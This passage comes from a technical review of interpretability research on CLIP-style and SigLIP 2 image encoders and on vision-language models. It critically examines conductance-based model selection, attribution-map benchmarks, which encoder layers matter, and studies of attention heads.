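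The difference in Recall@1 looks more impressive but amounts to two more correct first choices across 21 datasets, with 10 (0.476) for the conductance method and 8 (0.381) for SWAB. Even if the conductance method was right on every dataset where SWAB was, a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.5. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment ten times with different pictures, which shows how much the results depend on the pictures but not how well they would carry over to other datasets.

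The choice of settings also favours the method. Yang and colleagues report results for η = 2, γ = 5 and 25 pictures per source, which they chose as the best or best-balanced values on the same 21 datasets. NDCG@5 was stable across the settings they tried, but Kendall's τ ranged from 0.222 to 0.381, a range that includes SWAB's 0.318. With one picture per source, NDCG@5 was 0.585, lower than SWAB's.

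SWAB and ModelGPT may also have had an unfair advantage. Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, found that the usual evaluation of both methods selects their input features using the target's results. Correcting this lowered SWAB's scores slightly. If Yang and colleagues kept the usual procedure, their method's lead over SWAB is slightly understated.

More seriously, a better ranking score doesn't reliably mean a better choice of model. For each target, Kwon and colleagues measured how many points of accuracy a user would lose by taking a method's first choice instead of the best model. When they compared methods in pairs, the one with the higher Kendall's τ on the top five had the worse first choice 43.1% of the time. On average, SWAB's first choice was 7.39 points below the best model. Simply choosing the model with the highest average accuracy on the other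 datasets lost 5.83 points, and weighting those datasets by their textual similarity to the target reduced the loss to 4.66.

Kwon and colleagues did not run the conductance method, which uses images, whereas their own method uses only text. Their results suggest that highest average accuracy would be a harder baseline to beat than the average rank Yang and colleagues used.

### How much comes from conductance

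Yang and colleagues also kept the conductance profiles but replaced their distance with each of two symmetric measures. Cosine similarity gave an NDCG@5 of 0.639, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions, gave 0.640. Both are slightly above SWAB's 0.616, so about three-quarters of the method's reported lead over SWAB depends on how it compares the profiles.

They attribute the gap between 0.640 and 0.707 to asymmetry. But their distance also uses relative differences and block weights, which the other two do not. A fairer test of asymmetry would average the distances in the two directions and keep everything else the same.

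They did use that average in another analysis, to test whether a model is about equally accurate on datasets with similar profiles. For each of five models, they correlated the distance between profiles with the gap in accuracy across all 210 pairs of datasets. The correlations ranged from 0.011 to 0.131. A correlation would have to reach about 0.135 to be significant at the 5% level even if the pairs were independent, and they are not, because each dataset appears in 20 of them.

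Accuracy gaps are a poor measure for this purpose. A random guess is right half the time on PCam, which has two classes of tissue scans, and about 0.5% of the time on Stanford Cars, which has 196 classes. Two datasets can also be equally hard for different reasons. The selection method depends on a model's rank on a similar dataset being a good guide to its rank on the target, which could be true even if the correlations were zero. The correlations therefore don't refute the selection results, but they provide almost no support for them.

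### How the models cluster

The encoders have different numbers of blocks, so their profiles cannot be compared directly. Yang and colleagues instead compared how similar each model's profiles were for every pair of datasets. They grouped the models with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that leaves out points that do not clearly belong to any cluster. It found nine clusters and left out 15 of the 48 models.

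| Cluster | Size | Members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | ResNets trained on two small public collections |
| 1 | 4 | OpenAI's ResNets |
| 2 | 2 | "Base" ConvNeXts |
| 3 | 4 | Larger ConvNeXts and EVA01-g-14, a vision transformer |
| 4 | 6 | OpenAI's B-16 and two L-14 models, two models trained on filtered web data, and the multilingual model with SigLIP's image encoder |
| 5 | 2 | B-16 models trained on two related web collections |
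| 6 | 8 | Vision transformers of several sizes, including OpenAI's B-32 and one with a multilingual text encoder |
| 7 | 2 | Two B-32 models, one with a different text encoder |
| 8 | 2 | Two B-32 models, one with a multilingual text encoder |

Training data affects which cluster a model falls into. ResNet-101 is in cluster 1 when trained by OpenAI and in cluster 0 when trained on a small public collection. OpenAI's L-14 is in cluster 4, while three L-14 models trained on other data are in cluster 6. All four models trained on the MetaCLIP collection, from B-32 to H-14, do not belong to any cluster.

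Yang and colleagues count five clusters (3, 4, 6, 7 and 8) as mixing architectures, and conclude that the profiles capture more than architecture. However, they assign some models to a family by their text encoder, while the conductance comes entirely from the image encoder. The image encoders in clusters 4, 6, 7 and 8 are all vision transformers, and only cluster 3 combines two fundamentally different kinds.

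One pairing in cluster 1 is also uninformative because both models are OpenAI's ResNet-101. Their names differ only in the activation function, and both have an ImageNet accuracy of 62.28%.

Two models in the same cluster also don't necessarily use their blocks in the same way. One might process satellite pictures and textures mainly in its early blocks, and the other mainly in its late blocks. They would still look similar in this analysis as long as each treats the two datasets alike.

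### Embedding length and the similarity score

All the profiles explain the length of the image embedding, but the similarity score is a cosine and depends only on direction. The gradients show how separate the two quantities are. With t the unit-length text embedding and s the similarity score, the gradients with respect to v are

- for the length: v/‖v‖
- for the score: (t − s·v/‖v‖)/‖v‖

The dot product of the gradients of the length and the score is (s − s)/‖v‖ = 0, so they are perpendicular. Moving in the direction that increases the length fastest therefore doesn't change the score. Earlier in the encoder, the two gradients may not be perpendicular, because the blocks in between mix directions. A block can therefore affect both the length and the score, but we can't infer one effect from the other.

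Length could still matter if CLIP gave longer embeddings to pictures that match their captions well. Feng and Watanabe (2026), in *When Does Embedding Magnitude Matter?*, looked for this pattern in a trained CLIP B-32 model on COCO pictures and found practically no difference in length between matching and non-matching items, for pictures or for text. Letting length influence the score also made retrieval worse. Length did help in a few-shot classifier built on CLIP's features, but they had trained an extra two-layer network on top, so that result concerns the new network's output rather than CLIP's own embedding.

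Yang and colleagues chose length because it requires no labels or text prompts and uses every dimension of the embedding. They checked that it varies between pictures by measuring it on 50 pictures from each of six datasets. Its standard deviation was between 2% and 12% of its mean, depending on the model and dataset. They use length only to generate the profiles, not to measure accuracy or how well a model will transfer.

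That is a reasonable defence of the method as a predictor, but it doesn't mean the profiles show which blocks produce the similarity score. Even without labels, Yang and colleagues could have explained an output that depends on text. A zero-shot classifier needs the class names, so they could have used the score of the class the model chose for each picture.

### Why the profiles could predict without explaining

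The length of a picture's embedding depends partly on what the picture looks like. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2025) uses the sizes of the entries in CLIP's image embedding to help judge picture quality, and reports that these sizes vary considerably with content, even among pictures of similar quality.

Yang and colleagues' own measurements show the same pattern. For an L-14 model, the average embedding length was 21.6 on MNIST's handwritten digits and 20.9 on SVHN's house numbers, compared with 19.4 to 20.1 on the four other datasets. EVA02-B-16 also had its longest embeddings on MNIST and SVHN.

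A profile derived from length may therefore identify a dataset's visual style. If models that recognize handwritten digits well also tend to recognize house numbers well, profiles that are similar for the two datasets will improve the ranking, whether or not the blocks with high conductance are responsible for recognizing digits.

Several controls could separate these possibilities:

- Use the average embedding length itself as the profile. This takes one forward pass per picture, and if it predicted rankings equally well, the division into blocks would be unnecessary.
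- Give every model the profiles of a single model. If the rankings were just as good, the profiles' differences between models would not matter, although Yang and colleagues regard these differences as the method's main advantage.
- Shuffle the source weights among the datasets. When Kwon and colleagues did this with their text-based weights, the average loss rose from 4.66 to 9.08 points, worse than with equal weights, so their similarities did identify useful sources. Yang and colleagues report no such test.

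None of these would show that a high-conductance block contributes to the similarity score. Showing that would require an intervention, such as mean-ablation. If a block has much higher conductance on satellite pictures than on digits, mean-ablating it should lower accuracy more on the satellite pictures.

The method avoids one weakness of mean absolute conductance because step 4 compares each block only with the same block of the same model. However, the block weights in step 3 compare different blocks, so the problems with ranking layers by this measure still apply to that step.

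### Cost

Computing the profiles for one target picture took about 11.2 hours across the 48 models, and 150 pictures took about 180 hours. Running all the models on five labelled pictures took 2.7 hours. Yang and colleagues reply that the method is not meant to be fast. They say its advantages are that the target needs no labels and that the source profiles have to be computed only once.

That one-off computation is slow. Based on the two timings, each additional picture takes a little over an hour, so 25 pictures from each of 21 datasets would take about 600 hours if source pictures take equally long.

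Accuracy on five labelled pictures can't replace the conductance method, because it has only six possible values and most of the 48 models would tie. But 2.7 hours is more than three minutes per model for five forward passes, and most of that time probably goes to loading the models. If so, testing them on a few hundred labelled pictures would add little computing time, and it would measure the accuracy that the conductance method tries to predict. The method makes most sense where even that much labelling is impractical, as with medical scans that only a specialist can classify, though its results on such data are also the hardest to check.

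## How attributions differ between CLIP, SigLIP 2 and related models

Attributions can differ between two image-text encoders because the encoders compute differently, or because the attribution method has to change to fit each one. CLIP and SigLIP 2 differ in how they build the image embedding, in their loss and in their training data, so a direct comparison mixes the effects of all three. A few comparisons between more closely matched models help to separate these effects.

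### Adapting maps to attention pooling

Most methods for mapping a CLIP score onto the picture start from the class token, which SigLIP 2 lacks. Its attention-pooling head computes

u = Σᵢ αᵢ W hᵢ

v = u + MLP(LN(u))

where hᵢ is the final state of patch i, αᵢ is the attention weight the pooling head gives it, and W is a matrix (each attention head has its own weights and matrix, omitted here for simplicity). With the weights held fixed, u is a sum over patches, but v is not. Suppose each patch supplies one number, Whᵢ is 2 for the first patch and 0 for the second, both weights are ½, and the MLP term is max(0, u − 1). Then u is 1 and v is 1. Sent through alone with full weight, the first patch would give 3 and the second 0, which average 1.5.

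The difficulty comes from the MLP after attention pooling, not from the pooling itself. Bu and Gandelsman could decompose CLIP's ResNets because those models use attention pooling with no MLP after it.

In their metagame paper of May 2026, Baniecki and colleagues adapted three map methods to SigLIP 2:

- **Generic attention**, from 2021, tracks how much each position draws on each patch. It starts with a table R in which every position draws only on itself, and updates it at each layer by R ← R + ĀR. Ā is the layer's attention weights times their gradients, with negative values set to zero, averaged over heads. CLIP's map is the class token's row of R. For SigLIP 2, the pooling head's learned query takes the place of the class token, and the map is Ā_pool R.
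- **MaskCLIP**, from 2022, skips the attention weights of CLIP's last layer. It sends what each patch offers to that layer straight to the embedding space and takes the cosine with the text embedding. The SigLIP 2 version computes the embedding that the pooling head would produce if it gave all its attention to patch i.
- **Grad-ECLIP** multiplies a gradient factor by a spatial weight. For SigLIP 2, the gradient factor is the dot product of hᵢ with the score's gradient, averaged over all patch states. The spatial weight compares the patch's key in the last encoder layer with the average query of all patches there.

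In the Grad-ECLIP version, the averaged gradient reflects only the patches' content. This is because adding the same vector to every patch state shifts all the pooling head's attention scores equally, so the attention weights don't change. Apart from a constant, the first factor is proportional to how much patch i would raise the score per unit of attention, as in CLIP.

The spatial weight differs more from the original. CLIP's version takes its query from the class token, which collects the embedding, while the SigLIP 2 version takes it from an average patch, one layer before the pooling head. Like the original map, the SigLIP 2 map can highlight a patch that received almost no attention.

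### The same benchmark on three kinds of model

Baniecki and colleagues tested the three methods on CLIP, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2, a CLIP-style model trained on web data from around the world. They used the four-picture pointing game from their FIxLIP paper, which measures the share of credit that has the right sign. They also recomputed each map with words masked to get credits for word-patch pairs.

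| Method | Objects named | CLIP B-16 | MetaCLIP 2 H-14 | SigLIP 2 B-32 | SigLIP 2 L-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, map | 1 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| MaskCLIP, map | 1 | 0.30 | – | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Grad-ECLIP, map | 1 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Attention, pair credits | 1 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| MaskCLIP, pair credits | 1 | 0.86 | – | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Grad-ECLIP, pair credits | 1 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
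| Attention, pair credits | 4 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| MaskCLIP, pair credits | 4 | 0.89 | – | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Grad-ECLIP, pair credits | 4 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| FIxLIP | 4 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The ranking of the models depends on the attribution method. With four objects, CLIP ranks first and both SigLIP 2 models rank last when pair credits are computed from attention, but both SigLIP 2 models rank ahead of CLIP when Grad-ECLIP is used. These scores therefore don't show that one model matches words to regions better than another.

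Integrated Jacobians, the gradient method that credits pairs directly, does well on the two models with a class token and poorly on SigLIP 2. FIxLIP only masks inputs and records the resulting scores, so it needs no adaptation to the pooling head, and it scores 0.80 and 0.88 on the same models. SigLIP 2 evidently distinguishes the objects, and the low scores from Integrated Jacobians probably reflect how the method works on this architecture. It is unknown which part of the architecture is responsible.

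MaskCLIP's score of 0.30 on CLIP also reflects the scoring more than the model. When the text is one word, a pair credit is the map's value minus its value for an empty text, and this subtraction alone raises the score to 0.86. Suppose the cosine is 0.30 for patches on the named object and 0.22 in the other three pictures. The map is highest on the right picture, but all its values are positive, so only 0.30/0.96 = 31% of the credit has the right sign. If an empty text gives 0.24 everywhere, subtracting it leaves 0.06 on the object and −0.02 elsewhere, and all the credit has the right sign.

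The loss may contribute here. A cosine of 0.22 can mean a poor match in CLIP, whereas SigLIP 2's sigmoid loss could push mismatched patches towards zero or below. The L-16 model scores 0.89 without subtraction, which fits that explanation, but the B-32 model has the same loss and scores only 0.53.

The pair credits for CLIP and MetaCLIP 2 hardly depend on how the words are masked. Deleting words, blocking attention to them and replacing them with a filler gave scores within 0.05 of one another. Baniecki and colleagues do not report this check for SigLIP 2.

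LeGrad's maps overlapped far less with named objects for the original SigLIP than for an OpenCLIP model of the same size, but Bousselham and colleagues found a much smaller gap on deletion tests. Removing the least important regions first gave areas under the curve of 51.7 for SigLIP and 52.3 for OpenCLIP (higher is better), and removing the most important first gave 17.6 and 14.0 (lower is better). These areas also depend on each model's accuracy on intact pictures, so small differences mean little.

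### Why MaskCLIP fails on the largest model

The table has no MaskCLIP scores for MetaCLIP 2 because the maps were uninterpretable. Baniecki and colleagues suggest that the model's depth is the cause, though they did not test this. MaskCLIP assumes that what a patch contributes to the last layer still describes that patch, and its inventors tested it on a much smaller "Base" model. After the 32 layers of a "Huge" model, attention may have mixed information from the whole picture into every patch.

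Other results suggest that depth can't be the whole explanation. Maps from Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition overlapped better with named objects in OpenCLIP's H-14 model, which also has 32 layers, than in its B-16 model. However, the decomposition keeps the real attention weights, which MaskCLIP discards, and these weights may select the patches whose content is still local.

Training also affects how well patches keep their own content. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured whether features stay at the patches they describe when a language model reads the encoder's output. CLIP scored 0.201, while I-JEPA and DINOv2, which learn from images without captions, scored 0.702 and 0.927. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) similarly found that artifacts badly disrupt the attention maps of CLIP and of DeiT III, an image classifier.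 In DINOv2's example map, only one patch looked like an artifact. Adding extra positions to the sequence, called registers, suppressed artifacts further.

Running MaskCLIP on OpenCLIP's H-14 and on smaller MetaCLIP 2 models would distinguish between the two explanations. If depth causes the failure, MaskCLIP should fail on H-14 and work on the smaller MetaCLIP 2 models.

### From SigLIP to SigLIP 2

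The FIxLIP paper includes the original SigLIP as well as SigLIP 2, which helps to narrow down where a difference comes from. Baniecki and colleagues played the pointing game with these results:

| Size | Model | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-32 | CLIP | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| B-32 | SigLIP 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| B-16 | CLIP | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
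| B-16 | SigLIP | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| B-16 | SigLIP 2 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| L-16 | SigLIP | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| L-16 | SigLIP 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

One paper concludes that cross-modal interactions explain SigLIP 2 more faithfully than they explain CLIP. But the original SigLIP already has the sigmoid loss and the attention-pooling head, and at B-16 it scores within 0.03 of CLIP. Most of SigLIP 2's lead over CLIP at that size therefore appears only with its new training tasks and data. One of those tasks teaches the model where described objects are, which might help in a pointing game. However, SigLIP 2's lead over SigLIP disappears at L-16, so the new training does not help at every size.

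The figures for the SigLIP models also come from fewer tests. Their tokenizer splits "goldfish" and "ipod" into several pieces, so Baniecki and colleagues left out the games that use those words. This leaves only three of the ten combinations of classes when the text names all four objects. The researchers describe no such omission for CLIP, so a difference of 0.05 could come partly from which classes were tested.

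FIxLIP has also been observed to explain smaller models better than larger ones. The smaller models split images into fewer patches (49 in CLIP's B-32, compared with 256 in the L-16 models), and more patches make FIxLIP's credits harder to estimate. FIxLIP explains the original SigLIP no worse at L-16 than at B-16, so a bigger network isn't necessarily harder to explain.

### Which layers matter at different sizes

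Bousselham and colleagues varied the number of layers that LeGrad combines. When they removed the least important image regions first, LeGrad did best on B-16 with few layers, but improved on L-14 and H-14 as it included more. When they used LeGrad to outline objects, adding layers improved the results for all three model sizes up to a plateau, which came later in larger models. They infer that larger models gather information into the class token over more layers.

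However, L-14 has twice as many layers as B-16, so a larger number of layers isn't necessarily a larger share of the network. The benefit of using more layers also doesn't keep growing with model size. When Bousselham and colleagues used all layers instead of only the last, the area in the same kind of test rose by 5.2 points for L-14 but only 2.2 for H-14. LeGrad scores each layer separately, so these results show where useful maps appear but don't measure how much each layer adds to the final embedding.

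The effect of size on map quality depends on the method, too. These are the overlaps with named objects on OpenImages V7 for OpenCLIP models of three sizes:

| Method | B-16 | L-14 | H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeGrad | 48.4 | 47.7 | 46.5 |
| Decomposition into patch contributions | 9.4 | 21.7 | 23.7 |
| Grad-CAM, designed for convolutional networks | 8.7 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

Larger models appear easier to explain when only the second method is used, but harder when only the third is used.

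### One architecture, three training sets

Bousselham and colleagues also compared three L-14 models with the same architecture and loss but different training data, one trained on OpenAI's data, one on LAION-400M and one on MetaCLIP's data. For each object in the PascalVOC photographs, they averaged LeGrad's values inside the object's outline at each layer, then rescaled the averages so that the strongest layer got 1 and the weakest 0.

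The last layer had the most influence in the OpenAI and LAION models, and the second-to-last had the most in the MetaCLIP model. The LAION model's middle layers had more influence than those of the other two. In all the models, middle layers had more influence on the class "person" than on other classes. Bousselham and colleagues suspect this is because people are so common in the training data that the models learn to recognise them early.

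This is better evidence for an effect of training data than any comparison of CLIP with SigLIP 2, and it agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that some conductance clusters followed training data. But there is only one model per dataset, so we can't tell whether or how much the strongest layer varies between training runs on the same data. The rescaling also hides how much the layers differed, so the change from last to second-to-last could reflect a tiny difference.

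### Labelled heads in six CLIP models

In *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024) asked whether heads are easier to label in some models than in others. They ran TextSpan, which describes a head with a list of captions, on the last four layers of six models. They then had ChatGPT label each head, using five hand-labelled heads as examples.

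The entanglement score measures how often heads share a label. The association score is the share of heads for which at least three descriptions fit the label, as judged by hand.

| Model | Training data | Entanglement (lower is better) | Association (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-32 | OpenAI | 0.437 | 0.437 |
| B-32 | DataComp | 0.520 | 0.145 |
| B-16 | OpenAI | 0.500 | 0.354 |
| B-16 | LAION-2B | 0.541 | 0.166 |
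| L-14 | OpenAI | 0.359 | 0.453 |
| L-14 | LAION-2B | 0.343 | 0.562 |

Madasu and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more interpretable. The association scores strongly support this only for the models not trained by OpenAI. Four layers contain 48 heads in a Base model and 64 in a Large one, so the LAION scores correspond to 8 of 48 heads for Base and 36 of 64 for Large. OpenAI's B-32 and L-14 have almost the same score, at 21 of 48 and 29 of 64.

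Both L-14 models are less entangled than all the smaller models in the paper's table. The paper's text contradicts the table by saying that OpenAI's larger model is more entangled than its smaller ones.

The models in the B-16 rows have the same architecture but different training data, as do those in the L-14 rows. OpenAI's model has the higher association score at B-16 and the lower one at L-14, so neither dataset consistently gives clearer heads. With so few heads, a difference like 29 versus 36 out of 64 could easily be due to chance.

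The method may favour the model that ranks highest. Gandelsman and colleagues partly tailored their pool of descriptions to an L-14 model trained on LAION-2B. If Madasu and colleagues used that pool, it suits one of their six models especially well. The last four layers are also a third of the layers in a "Base" model but only a sixth of those in a "Large" one, so the heads come from different stages of processing.

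Later work suggests that a single label per head is a poor measure. Basile and colleagues showed in 2025 that late heads vary along many directions, and Gentile and colleagues label several directions per head. Bu and Gandelsman argue that CLIP's ResNets have too few heads for the number of concepts they learn, so each head has to encode several. A model's heads may be easy to label only because their strongest directions happen to match captions.

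### Confounds and matched pairs

Several differences could account for a gap between the attributions of CLIP and SigLIP 2:

| Difference | How it can change attributions |
|---|---|
| Readout | Methods need adapting, and CLIP's patches can't affect the score after the last block, while SigLIP 2's can |
| Loss | CLIP's scores have no natural zero, which affects the signs of credits |
| Training data and tasks | The same architecture can learn to use different layers and heads |
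| Tokenizer | A word may be one token in one model and several in another, which splits its credit |
| Image resolution | B-32 has 49 patches at CLIP's 224 pixels and 64 at SigLIP 2's 256 |
| Depth | "The last four layers" covers a different share of each model |
| Score scale | FIxLIP explains the cosine times a learned constant, about 100 for CLIP and 112 for SigLIP 2 |

Some of these differences are easy to remove. Researchers can choose words that are single tokens in both models, use model versions with the same number of patches, and compare layers by relative depth. Dividing the attributions by each model's learned constant puts them on the same scale. The pointing game doesn't need this step because its score is a ratio.

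Testing the effect of any other difference requires models that differ only in that respect. The three L-14 models come close to differing only in training data. SigLIP and SigLIP 2 share an architecture and a loss, so comparing them tests the new training as a whole but doesn't show which task or part of the data matters.

*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) offers a useful design for testing the effect of the readout. DINOv2's official classifier reads the class token together with the average of all patches. To check that this didn't distort their reading of individual patches, the researchers froze the encoder and trained a second classifier on the class token alone. Its accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's. The same approach would work for SigLIP 2. Researchers could freeze the encoder, train a simple readout that averages the patches to reproduce the model's embeddings,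 and compute attributions through both readouts. Any difference between the attributions would come from the readout, because the encoder would be identical.

None of these studies compares two encoders that differ only in whether they were trained with a softmax or a sigmoid loss. That comparison would require training the same architecture on the same data with each loss, preferably several times. It would show whether the sigmoid loss is why SigLIP 2 maps give negative values to the wrong objects even when the map for an empty text isn't subtracted first.

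## Which encoder layers matter when a language model reads them

Many models that write text about pictures use the image encoder from CLIP or SigLIP without the text encoder or the similarity score. A small network called a connector turns the encoder's patch vectors into vectors that a language model can process alongside the words of a question. The output to explain is then the language model's score, or logit, for the next word of its answer.

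The patch vectors often come from a layer before the last. LLaVA, a widely used open model, takes them from CLIP's second-to-last layer, and versions of InternVL use their encoder's last or fourth-from-last layer. Layers after the chosen one don't affect the answer, even if they would add a lot to a similarity score.

### Reading CLIP at each of its 24 layers

In *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of OpenAI's L-14 model by training 24 text-generating models, each with a connector that read a different layer. The encoder stayed frozen, the language model had 1.4 billion parameters, and the training data were 558,000 captioned pictures and 665,000 conversations about pictures.

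They also grouped the layers into shallow (1 to 12), middle (13 to 20) and deep (21 to 24), based on the cosine similarity of their states. The table shows scores for some of the layers on tests of reading text in pictures (TextVQA), answering general questions (GQA), judging spatial relations and depth (CVBench), and not reporting objects that aren't there (POPE). Higher scores are better.

| Layer | Group | TextVQA | GQA | CVBench | POPE |
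|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Shallow | 8.1 | 41.8 | 42.7 | 72.3 |
| 12 | Shallow | 16.6 | 50.4 | 41.8 | 80.6 |
| 18 | Middle | 31.4 | 54.4 | 47.3 | 84.3 |
| 19 | Middle | 18.3 | 48.3 | 45.7 | 81.5 |
| 20 | Middle | 32.1 | 54.8 | 47.3 | 84.8 |
| 23 | Deep | 33.7 | 54.6 | 44.3 | 84.0 |
| 24 | Deep | 30.6 | 53.6 | 46.7 | 83.7 |

The second-to-last layer did best on half of the measures, including both tests of reading text, and the last layer did best on none. Middle layers did best on CVBench, on finding a described object and, by 0.2 points, on GQA. Shallow layers were nearly useless for reading text, and adding training images that contain text did not help layer 3.

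The weakness of the last layer is fairly well established, because Chen and colleagues found it again with language models of 2.7 and 7 billion parameters. The case for middle layers is less secure. The TextVQA score drops from 31 at layer 18 to 18 at layer 19, then returns to 32 at layer 20. Neighbouring layers of a frozen encoder have similar states, so this drop more likely reflects differences between training runs than what the layers contain. If so, a lead of 0.2 points is not meaningful, and even layer 18's 3.0-point lead over layer 23 on CVBench is doubtful. With more training data, that lead shrank to 0.8 points and then 0.6.

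Feeding several layers to the connector at once gives better evidence that middle layers hold extra information. The model scored 37.7 on TextVQA with layers 18 and 23 together, compared with 33.7 with layer 23 alone. Adding layer 3 did not change the score. Part of the gain could come from the connector, which has more weights when it reads more layers.

### Why this fits with the late-layer result

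Gandelsman and colleagues found that the last four attention layers write most of the information needed for classification into CLIP's image embedding. In an L-14 model these are layers 21 to 24, which Chen and colleagues call deep. Yet a language model can do without some or all of them.

However, the two studies measured different things. Ablating direct effects shows what a layer adds to the embedding, while reading a layer shows what has accumulated in the patch states by that point. The state after layer 18 contains everything that layers 1 to 18 have added, so a good score there means that the information is available, but earlier layers may have supplied it.

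The late heads also copy content from the patches into the class token, and they can copy only what the patches already hold. The late-layer result would therefore lead us to expect useful patch states in the middle of the encoder. CLIP has to collect this content in a single vector, while a language model can read the patches directly.

Chen and colleagues say the last layer is weak because contrastive training suppresses local detail. A simpler explanation is that CLIP's loss doesn't train the final patch states, though it does train those one block earlier because the last block's attention reads them.

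By this argument, SigLIP's last layer should be less of a problem, because its attention-pooling head reads the final patch states. Chen and colleagues tested only CLIP, so it is still an open question whether the second-to-last layer is also best for SigLIP.

### Heads that carry the picture into the text

Once the patch vectors enter the language model, its attention heads have to move information from the image positions to the positions where the answer forms. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied which heads do this when a model names the main object in a photograph, in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*. They tested ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families on 200 COCO pictures that each model had named correctly.

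Blocking a head meant replacing the keys and values it reads from the picture with averages over 100 other pictures. The head could still pass on information from the text. Blocking one head at a time revealed little. In 80% of cases, no single head in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 accounted for more than 5% of the logit.

They therefore adapted COAR, Shah and colleagues' regression on random ablations. For each picture, they blocked a random 75% of the heads, recorded the answer's logit, and repeated this 10,000 times. They then fit a linear formula to predict the logit from which heads were unblocked. The formula explained between 77% and 92% of the variance on held-out ablations, depending on the model.

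The heads with the largest weights were mostly in the middle and later layers. Similar heads mattered for pictures of similar objects, even when one was a photograph and another a sketch. How strongly a head attended to the picture was only weakly related to its weight. Early heads in the LLaVA models attended strongly to the picture but contributed almost nothing.

Kim and colleagues checked the ranking with versions of the insertion and deletion tests. They first blocked every head and counted how many they had to restore to recover 80% of the logit. Then they started from the intact model and counted how many heads they had to block to reduce the logit to 20%. In both tests, their ranking needed fewer heads than rankings by attention or single ablations. But the deletion count was much higher than the insertion count, and the gap grew with model size, so a small set of heads can be enough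 to recover most of the logit without being necessary for it.

Information from the image went mainly to the marker that opens the model's turn and to the last token before the answer, not to the words of the question. Letting only those two positions receive it preserved 98% of the logit in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 82% in the largest InternVL and Qwen models. A few of the object's patches mattered, as did some background patches, the latter perhaps because the encoder had stored information about the whole image there.

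These weights describe models with three-quarters of their picture-reading heads blocked, and the test of the formula blocked the same proportion, so it is less certain how well the weights describe the intact model. The task is also among the easiest kinds of visual question, and Kim and colleagues don't know whether the results extend to reasoning or to locating objects. Analyzing one picture took 0.81 hours on a graphics processor.

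### Swapping the picture for a similar one

Activation patching needs a second input, which earlier work on text-generating models made by adding random noise to the picture's vectors. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) instead used semantic image pairs, which are two real pictures that differ in one labelled respect, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. The question offers both animals as answers. The researchers run the model on the goat picture, insert activations from the puppy run one component at a time, and measure how far the logits move back towards "puppy".

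Golovanevsky and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and BLIP, an older model in which separate cross-attention heads read the image. When they used noise, only the last MLP layer seemed to matter. When they used image pairs, the early and middle MLP layers seemed to matter too. They regard the second pattern as correct because it resembles earlier findings in language models, but this resemblance is only suggestive, not proof.

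Real pairs can also differ in background. The researchers expect this to matter little, because image encoders recognise objects in varied settings. To show that the method doesn't depend on curated pairs, they had an image generator change one element of a picture, for example replacing the sand a man is sitting on with a chair. The layer patterns were much the same, which also suggests that background differences don't explain them.

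Golovanevsky and colleagues then looked for attention heads whose effect was at least two standard deviations above average on all three datasets. BLIP had three such heads, and attention maps suggested that one picks out the object named in the text. In LLaVA, the heads that mattered for both picture and text changes seemed only to spread attention away from a few uninformative patches. They conclude that LLaVA's heads, unlike BLIP's, do not link words to objects.

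That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' results for the same model. When they translated the outputs of LLaVA's highest-weighted heads into words, several gave the name of the object, such as "dog" or "boat". The ten heads they list for three example pictures are all in layers 14 to 20. All the heads that NOTICE identifies as important only for picture changes are also in those layers, but no head appears on both lists.

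The two methods agree on which layers carry the picture into the text but not yet on which heads, possibly because they select for different things. NOTICE looks for heads that matter across every task, so it misses heads that specialise in certain objects. It also patches one head at a time, which Kim and colleagues found unreliable in this model, and it infers each head's role from where the head attends, although attention was a poor guide to importance in their tests. A smaller problem with the LLaVA list is that the paper's text names head 2 in layer 28, while its table names head 7.

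### How much credit goes to the picture

Integrated gradients can divide the credit for an answer between picture and text. Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, did this for one word, "nature", as part of a larger study. They asked Qwen2.5-VL to rate how concrete the word is from 1 to 5, and varied the accompanying picture. People rate it 2.92.

| Picture | Model's rating | Picture's share of credit |
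|---|---|---|
| Plain white | 3 | 0.2% |
| Random noise | 3 | 4.5% |
| Photograph from ImageNet | 5 | 7.8% |
| Photograph from Wikimedia | 5 | 9.9% |

Replacing the white picture with a photograph, with the text unchanged, moved the rating from 3 to 5, even though the picture's share in the last row is less than a tenth. So the last row does not show that the rating was 90% due to the text.

The photograph's share of the credit depends on the baseline. Jiang and colleagues replaced the whole question with padding tokens and the picture with a black one, so the credit explains why the logit for "5" is higher than it would be with no question at all. Suppose the word "nature" raises that logit by 2, the rest of the question's wording by 7 and the photograph by 1. The photograph's share is then 10%. It would be 33% if the baseline replaced only "nature" and the photograph, and 100% if it replaced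 only the photograph. To find out why the model answered 5 instead of 3, it would be better to attribute the difference between those two logits, with the white picture as the baseline.

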